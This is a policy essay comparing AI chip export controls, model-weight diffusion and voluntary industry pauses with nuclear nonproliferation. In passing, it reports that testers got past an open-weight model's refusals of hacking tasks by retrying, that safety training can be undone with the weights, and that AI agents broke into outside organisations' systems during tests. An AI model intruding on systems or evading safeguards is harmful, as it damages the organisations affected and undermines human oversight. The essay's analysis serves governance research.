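
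The rule can also apply to chips already in place. A foreign data centre must get permission to start renting them to a company from a listed country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Separately, exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the US government sees a high risk that they will be diverted.

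American agencies disagreed about this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pointedly describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau now also holds that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which contradicts its earlier advice and may be hard to defend in court. The House has passed a bill that would put controls on remote access into law (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out (Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

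The best-known smuggling investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. American officials began investigating it in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police that June, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight more months. It also cites an October 2025 claim that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

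US prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six other investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on suspicion of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutions cover only detected smuggling, so the real total could be much larger.

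We can judge the significance of such quantities by how large a model they could train. According to Belfield, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. We assume that an H100 or H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training achieves 40 per cent of this, and that a run lasts 90 days. For the last row, we also assume that the number of operations used to train frontier models has kept doubling about every six months since GPT-4's release, the long-run rate that Ansari reports.

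| Quantity | Chips | Training in 90 days, in multiples of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rental limit in the 2026 rule | 750 | 0.1 |
| Alleged Megaspeed shipments, at $40,000 a chip | 50,000 | 8 |
| H200 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 90 |
| A frontier run in late 2026 | 820,000 | 130 |

These figures are rough, and a company with newer chips would need fewer. By this estimate, the alleged shipments would supply about 6 per cent of the chips a frontier run needs, and only if somebody gathered them all in one place. Smugglers would have to move many times that number to keep a Chinese developer at the frontier. The sales that Washington approved and Beijing held up could have made a far bigger difference.

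A model well behind the frontier can still be useful, and 50,000 chips could train one several times larger than GPT-4. Smuggled chips are also easier to use than smuggled centrifuges. Libya lacked people who could make its centrifuges work, but Chinese companies have plenty of engineers who already know how to use Nvidia's products, so getting the chips across the border is nearly all of the work.

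### Chips and uranium compared

| | Nuclear material and equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among suppliers | 48 governments with shared guidelines | American rules, with help from a few allies |
| Detectability | uranium and plutonium are radioactive; a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide | chips give off no radiation; a large data centre is easy to see |
| Quantity needed | about 25 kg of uranium-235 for one weapon | no fixed amount |
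| Civilian demand | few countries need their own enrichment plant | companies in most industries want the chips or their output |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors with rights under a treaty | company records, and visits if the host government agrees |

The United States can restrict AI chips without waiting for 48 governments to agree, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group must. The main chip designer is based in the United States, and it needs only a handful of allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. But chip controls depend heavily on one government, which changed its policy on sales to China at least three times in 2025. No single member can rewrite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, although the group is slow and quarrelsome.

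A more serious problem is that nobody can say how many chips make a country dangerous. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material to worry about. In AI, frontier training runs keep growing, while better algorithms and hardware let developers match last year's models with less compute. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls may therefore only delay the spread of a capability, and that governments would have to use the delay to prepare. They also see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up), which lets others use the model without training it themselves.

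Data centres are easier to find than enrichment plants. A small centrifuge plant needs very little electricity, while the sites that train leading models can need more than 100 megawatts. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that satellites could easily spot undeclared data centres. Working out what a data centre is doing is harder, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as an AI training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

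Civilian demand makes strict controls on AI chips expensive. Suppliers could refuse to sell enrichment plants because hardly any customer had a good reason to want one, but the chips used to train AI models are also used to recommend films and search for new medicines. The November rule exempts commercial recommendation systems for this reason. Belfield argues that the controls cover very little of the electronics industry, since the most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 chips. This makes the rules easier to administer, but those chips are also among the most valuable.

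Chip controls lag furthest behind nuclear controls on inspection. IAEA inspectors can count and measure uranium and check the result against a state's records, whereas American officials could visit Megaspeed only with Singapore's cooperation. Under the new rule, data centres check who owns their customers, and suppliers keep records of those checks. If a data centre will not provide this information, the supplier must presume that the use is forbidden, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American companies need no licence for the five high-risk countries if they report every month. Lawyers and salespeople therefore do much of the checking that inspectors do for uranium, and they lose business if they find a problem.

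Belfield proposes filling the gap with an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that accepted the agency's safeguards. He expects countries to join because they need to keep buying chips. Highly enriched uranium stays usable for a very long time, but chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that broke the rules would soon miss out on the next generation. He suggests starting with a register of who owns which chips, which would need reports from only six companies. Belfield admits that the agreement would divide the world into haves and have-nots, as critics say the NPT does. China would also have to accept rules written by the countries that now refuse to sell to it.

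### Scarcity from policy and scarcity from demand

Advanced chips are scarce even for buyers who face no legal restrictions. Demand from AI data centres exceeds what factories can produce, and in 2026 it also left phone and computer makers short of memory chips. This scarcity limits who can train large models, but it favours the companies that pay most, however careful or reckless they are.

The two kinds of scarcity also affect each other. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the bank Jefferies estimates the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. If she is right, obeying the rule costs the company almost nothing for now. Reactor makers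 in the 1960s, by contrast, were short of customers.

When factories eventually catch up with demand for chips, every blocked sale will lose Nvidia income, and the company will have more reason to press for looser export rules. It lobbied hard for sales to China even during the shortage. If a government believes its export controls caused a scarcity that was really due to high demand, the controls may prove much weaker than it thought. Groves made a similar mistake when he took a temporary shortage of uranium for a lasting one.

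### Putting the inspector in the chip

Many researchers hope that the chips themselves could make up for the lack of inspectors. Ansari reviewed 20 proposals for doing this and rated how close each is to use. The ones that work today mostly depend on the chips' owner cooperating. Cloud companies already record who uses their chips, how many they use and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. It was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

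One of the simpler ideas is a location check, in which a trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip in China cannot reply to a computer in Europe as quickly as a chip in Europe can. The check is hard to cheat because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. Hendrycks and colleagues say it could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and could be added to existing chips with a software update.

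That is precise enough to distinguish Germany from China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from southern Malaysia, or Hong Kong from Shenzhen. Location checks also don't prevent companies from renting chips in other countries. A check would correctly show that a chip was in a Malaysian data centre even if a company in Beijing was renting it to train a model.

Other proposals would limit what a chip can do. A chip might need a new digital licence at regular intervals to keep working, or be unable to connect to more than a set number of other chips, so that nobody could build a large cluster without permission. Such features would make smuggled chips less useful. They would also let a foreign government switch off a customer's data centre, which would give many customers another reason to buy Chinese chips or develop their own.

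A treaty would need something more ambitious, a meter inside each chip that counts its operations and cannot lie. Ansari describes three designs:

- Engineers could scatter up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip. These would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but they would lie exposed on its surface.
- A separate guard processor in a sealed case could watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and an attacker would have only one thing to defeat.
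- Chips already contain counters that help engineers find faults, and these could double as meters. This is the cheapest option, and Ansari considers it the easiest to tamper with.

No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A project that began at the end of 2026 would therefore produce a usable system between about 2032 and 2034.

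Ansari thinks it is enough for the meters to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do. A state can open a sealed container, but inspectors will be able to see that someone opened it. This standard is sensible, but it works only if inspectors have access and other governments act on what they find. Iran's removal of the agency's monitoring equipment in 2022 was widely known, but that did not get the equipment put back. Without an agreement on inspections, inspectors could not see a broken seal on a chip in a Chinese data centre.

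The timetable also depends on the supply chain staying as it is. In 2024 Belfield thought it would probably stay concentrated for the foreseeable future, because rivals had failed to break into it despite very high profits. Ansari thinks the opportunity is already shrinking and could be gone by about the time the meters are ready. China's refusal of American chips in 2026 supports Ansari's view, since Chinese companies now have to buy from domestic makers and help them improve. If those makers catch up, the chips that the United States and its allies most want to watch could lack meters, even if every chip made in the allied countries has one.

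## AI models after training: copying, imitation and falling costs

Controls on chips can limit who trains an advanced AI model, but they do much less to limit who gets it afterwards. Pakistan stole its centrifuge plans but still had to make fissile material for every bomb. Someone who gets a trained model's weights, by contrast, needs only enough chips to run it, and can pass on a copy the same day.

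### Publishing, stealing and imitating a model

Some developers publish their models' weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. That is by far the most of any open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model is about 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. Running it is harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips. Few individuals own that many, but a small company could buy or rent them.

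Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains why this matters in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. It gives up all of these options when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

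The institute also gives good reasons to publish model weights. Users can run an open-weight model without sending their data to its developer, nobody can take it away from them, and safety researchers can examine it directly. The American government could not take back Zippe's centrifuge reports after releasing them either, but their readers still had to build a centrifuge.

Theft is the second risk, and it has a nuclear precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. In one of them, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that even AI companies as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak their main ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. Model weights are harder to steal than ideas in one respect, because nobody can memorize terabytes of data.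 But a thief who gets the weights has a finished model, whereas the designs the Soviet spies stole were useless without plutonium.

A rival can also imitate a model without seeing its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Google complains of the same practice, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times. An AI company that sells answers therefore gives customers material they can use to imitate its model, whereas a power company that sells electricity from a reactor does not help its customers build reactors.

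In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He thinks it lets a company get close to the best models' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Smaller copies also perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. A model with 32 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. A developer can also keep its strongest model private, which prevents imitators from copying it until it goes on sale.

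### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests. For each day in that period, Epoch found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the overall lag has not been shrinking.

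Open-weight models' lag behind closed models may have shrunk on hacking. The UK institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for the leading open-weight models of 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on cyber capabilities.

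The true gap is probably wider than these tests suggest. Epoch notes that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and that the leading developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

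Even doubled to eight months, Epoch's figure is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed to match the American bomb, and the Soviets had spies in the American project and Stalin's full support.

The lag also depends on what a few companies choose to publish. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Ho points out that developers keep changing their minds about openness. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, and Meta is less enthusiastic about open ones than it was. If a few such companies stopped publishing, the lag would grow even without export controls. American policy has little influence on this choice, since the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk leave out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

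### How fast the cost of a capability falls

A group that cannot get a model's weights can train its own, and this becomes cheaper every year as developers find better algorithms and data. Researchers measure the trend by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability.

The lowest of the main estimates, a factor of about 3 per year, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The study used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar figures of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about 3 from a study of falling prices.

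In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about 6-fold each year. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They then estimated how much a model improves when its developer only adds compute, and credited the remaining improvement to better methods. The weak point is the estimate of compute's effect, which relies on just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

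The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which was also published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. For each level of capability, the paper takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least training compute up to that point, and fits a line through them. The median result was 16 times a year and a weighted average was nearly 60. But the results for single levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests that a few unusual models or bad compute estimates can greatly change the answer. The paper's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

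These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 leaves out the later stages of training, while the figures of 16 to 60 include them, along with any help a developer got by imitating earlier models. The broader measure is more relevant to how AI spreads, because latecomers will use whatever help they can get, but it is less reliable. One critic objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and that many use extra compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The critic still agreed that 3 was too low, and made a forecast that implied a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds that the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own guess is 10.

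A small difference in the yearly rate leads to a very large difference in the computing required after a few years. If a capability needs C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, after t years it needs C ÷ rᵗ. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations, about five times the number used to train GPT-4. The last column uses the same assumptions about chips as the estimates of smuggled computing power in the previous section.

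| Yearly fall | Operations needed in five years | H100 or H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10²⁶ | 32,000 for 90 days |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 130 for 90 days |
| 6 times | 10²² | 4 for 90 days |
| 16 times | 10²⁰ | 1 for about three days |

If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a state could keep such a capability from small companies for a while, but if it falls by a factor of 6, a university department could train the model. The number would fall below the 750 chips that Chinese companies may rent under the November rule in about three and a half years at the slower rate and about two years at the faster one. At a factor of 60, after five years one chip could train the model in about five minutes, which is hard to believe and suggests that the highest rates cannot last that long.

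Even the middle rows may overstate the savings. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training came from innovations that save more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Ho reports, switching to the design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times bigger. Savings measured on the largest models may therefore be smaller for someone with four chips.

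Enrichment also became much cheaper, but by Kemp's account this took two decades. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell by 3 times a year, it would take about five years to fall by almost three hundred times, the difference in cost between K-25 and Kemp's small centrifuge plant. At 6 times a year, it would take a little over three years. Governments had time to write the NPT, organise the suppliers and revise their rules while centrifuges spread. AI policymakers may have to do the equivalent within one or two terms of office.

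### Horowitz and Kahn against the nuclear model

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, give three arguments that governments should not model AI policy on nonproliferation at all.

Horowitz and Kahn write that AI is useful for almost everything, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is a weapon. They also argue that AI lacks an input that a cartel could withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Finally, even a crude old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so nearly all that matters is whether it has one, whereas AI, like engines or aircraft carriers, gains value gradually as its quality improves. Horowitz and Kahn would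 rather rely on the bodies that already set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications, and they warn that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from that effort.

Their account of the nuclear side is too simple. They say that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in few places, but fissile material stayed scarce because it was hard to make, not because ore was lacking. They also describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel. That fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but alliances and the threat of punishment did more to limit the bomb than supply controls did. Showing that a cartel would fail for AI therefore doesn't address much of the nuclear precedent.

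Their point that AI models gain value gradually is stronger, and it makes the spread of older models less alarming. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still frighten any government in 2026, while few would pay much for the best AI model of 2023. But some abilities become useful at a threshold rather than gradually. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. The existence of a better model elsewhere makes little difference to someone planning such an attack.

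### What scarce compute still limits

Supporters of compute controls can accept that models leak and still argue that the frontier depends on chips. According to Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) combined. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and imitators still have to run many of their own. Ho doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Supporters are right about who leads, but the lead is short. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months.

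Compute also limits how many copies of a model someone can run. Each additional copy needs chips to run on, even if the weights are free, so in this respect AI is more like the bomb. A government that wanted AI systems to do the work of a million researchers would need an enormous number of chips. Ho expects this limit to matter more in the next few years as the leading companies use their own models to speed up research. The limit offers little protection against smaller uses. In the UK institute's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

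A delay can still be useful if defenders act before it ends. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls provide time, and that the question is how to use it. The UK institute sees the lag of open-weight models the same way. Organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities reach people nobody can monitor. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. But a critic quoted by The Next Web notes that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. In the nuclear cases, delay helped when a ruler lost power or a government changed its mind, which usually took years. Four to seven months is enough time to repair a browser, but probably not enough for every hospital to install the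 repair.

### Where the literature agrees

The works Hatz reviews agree more than the public debate over the nuclear analogy suggests. Most hold that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, although military uses of it could start one. Most also reject simply copying the IAEA, because software is much harder to track than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and no event has given governments a common view of the danger as Hiroshima did.

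Researchers agree less about secrecy and inspection. One study finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited success in keeping fission research secret before the war, and another argues that secrecy damages the trust that cooperation needs. Many authors doubt that anyone could verify an AI treaty. Mauricio Baker thinks verification could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early.

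Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people learn from past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection favours that conclusion. She included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so the agreement she finds is among people who already thought the comparison worth making. They also offer little help with controlling published weights, since many of them consider hardware the easiest thing to control.

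## Restraint in AI: whether a norm could form

Even if chip controls only delay the spread of AI, developers and governments can still choose to hold back, and in 2026 some did. Their promises differ from the nuclear norm in an important way, which is who makes them. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while five countries keep theirs. Most of the 2026 AI pledges came from the leading companies, which promised to slow down or take more care with their own models. That is closer to the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to stop improving their arsenals.

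### What the nuclear norm had

Several conditions helped the nuclear norm to grow after 1961. AI meets few of them so far.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A visible catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | break-ins by AI agents during tests |
| A clear line between having and not having | a test explosion or a finished weapon | no agreed threshold |
| Little civilian value in the weapon itself | almost none | the same model can do civilian and harmful work |
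| A near-universal treaty | 191 states have joined the NPT | voluntary pledges and talks between two governments |
| Substitutes offered by allies | security guarantees | access to AI services, which the provider can withdraw |

A clear threshold may be the hardest of these to supply, and a government that has not defined one will struggle to accuse another of crossing it. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapon-grade uranium, and that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. The American government is still settling its terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing in law, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), and the president's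 science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition.

AI's civilian value is nearly as big an obstacle to a norm. Sweden kept its reactors when it stopped pursuing the bomb, but a company that gives up its most capable model also gives up its best product. Governments may find it easier to agree to prohibit uses of AI that have almost no civilian value, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Such an agreement would resemble the taboo on using nuclear weapons more than the norm against acquiring them, so it would not limit who has the models.

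A norm of restraint in AI could start without a treaty, as the nuclear norm did. The UN called for a nonproliferation treaty seven years before the NPT opened for signature, and Sweden had effectively stopped its weapons work by the time it opened. Without the NPT, though, the nuclear norm would probably have been weaker when Ukraine had to decide whether to keep its warheads.

### The summer's incidents as a warning

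In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Two years earlier, in a RAND study titled *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) had noted that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research, including many of its signatories. He thought the outcome might be different if an incident made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks and trusted organisations could turn the alarm into shared rules.

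The incidents had some of the effect Vermeer described. Both companies suspended parts of their work within weeks. In November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cited the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who used the break-ins to argue for an AI hotline. He wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems by accident, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not attacking. But no general moratorium followed, and the incidents left nothing like the pictures from Hiroshima. Vermeer doubts that AI will ever frighten the public as nuclear weapons do, partly because experts can describe a nuclear war in far more detail than an AI catastrophe.

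A warning can also make a technology more attractive. Hiroshima, for example, led Sweden's commanders to consider a bomb of their own. AI agents that can break into a well-defended company alarm most people but are also useful to an intelligence service. The summer's incidents may therefore have persuaded some governments to restrain AI and others to acquire more of it.

### Pledges and pauses

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise had been one of the clearest examples of a developer committing in advance to restraint. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

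In July AI employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In late September OpenAI suspended a much wider range of work with its most capable models and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

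Anthropic paused some of its work six months after giving up its promise to pause. The incidents probably influenced the company more than any written policy. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and these pauses were much narrower than a halt to AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to broaden these separate decisions into a general approach. In an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however,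 implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Companies were quickest to accept outside evaluation, the step that burdens them least. It does not take away a company's lead, while an agreement on pace might. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also get them into legal trouble. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His agency is already investigating several of the companies.

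### The White House accord

Trump opposed limits for most of 2026. By 14 September he had dismissed calls for guardrails (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

In the one-page accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for enforcing repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* summarises a report's argument that the government will depend on what the companies tell it until it can test advanced models itself.

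Voluntary commitments may gain some force later, even if nobody can enforce them now. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter write that they can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and one of its tasks is to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. If a court treats independent audits as normal practice, a developer that skipped them could be easier to sue. The NPT similarly gained support once governments had offices and budgets devoted to it.

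That process has barely begun. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the new body first met at the end of October, and its report is due around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

### Washington and Beijing

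The American and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI in May 2026 after a break of about two years. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks about the technology. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times, said much depends on whether the text of the agreement defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

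The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. He said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

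Trump then announced that he and Xi would develop "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. He said the trouble with super intelligence is that "it may be too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the announcement as a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win.

These promises cover accidents and one kind of use. Neither government has to stop improving its AI or stop its companies from publishing model weights. Both also kept competing. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips three days before the meeting, and Trump said the day after the meeting that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for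 AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump felt free to hold the talks because Trump is confident America is ahead.

### Rivalry and the small number of developers

The usual objection to any norm among AI developers is that commercial rivalry will defeat it, because a company that slows down loses customers, staff and investors to one that does not. Anthropic practically conceded the point in its February policy, which made a pause depend on how far behind its competitors were. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to professional norms, which they think work when experts agree on what they want and neither profit nor national security gives them a stronger reason to break them. Thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that could have improved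 drone strikes, and the company let it lapse. But Google and Microsoft later dismissed members of their AI ethics teams as competition grew.

Those who think a norm could form reply that only a few developers need to comply. The nuclear norm had to influence dozens of governments, while a handful of companies train the most capable models. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that members of a small group can more easily learn what the others are doing and identify who broke a rule. Companies are also easier to punish than states, because governments can fine them.

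A small group is more likely to keep a promise, but one defector matters more. Suppose each of six companies has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all six comply is about 53 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for a group of twenty. The nuclear norm survived the bombs of India, Pakistan and North Korea because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues observe, the tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first. But an AI company that keeps training models while its rivals stop might take the lead from all of them.

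How much of their lead American developers would lose by pausing therefore depends on how long they pause. Epoch AI found that American models are ahead of Chinese ones by an average of seven months. If every American developer paused for two weeks, they would lose about a fifteenth of that lead. If they paused for a year, they would lose all of it unless Chinese companies stopped as well. American companies can undergo audits and pause briefly without China's agreement and without losing much of their lead, but they would need its agreement for a long slowdown. They would also need it to limit open-weight models, since Chinese companies publish most of the best ones and none of those companies signed the White House accord.

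### NPT+

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their closest adaptation of the nuclear system "NPT+". A few countries would have the most advanced AI, keep it from spreading to others, and agree on how to use it. Other countries would receive economic benefits as compensation, for instance by using the models over the internet without getting the weights.

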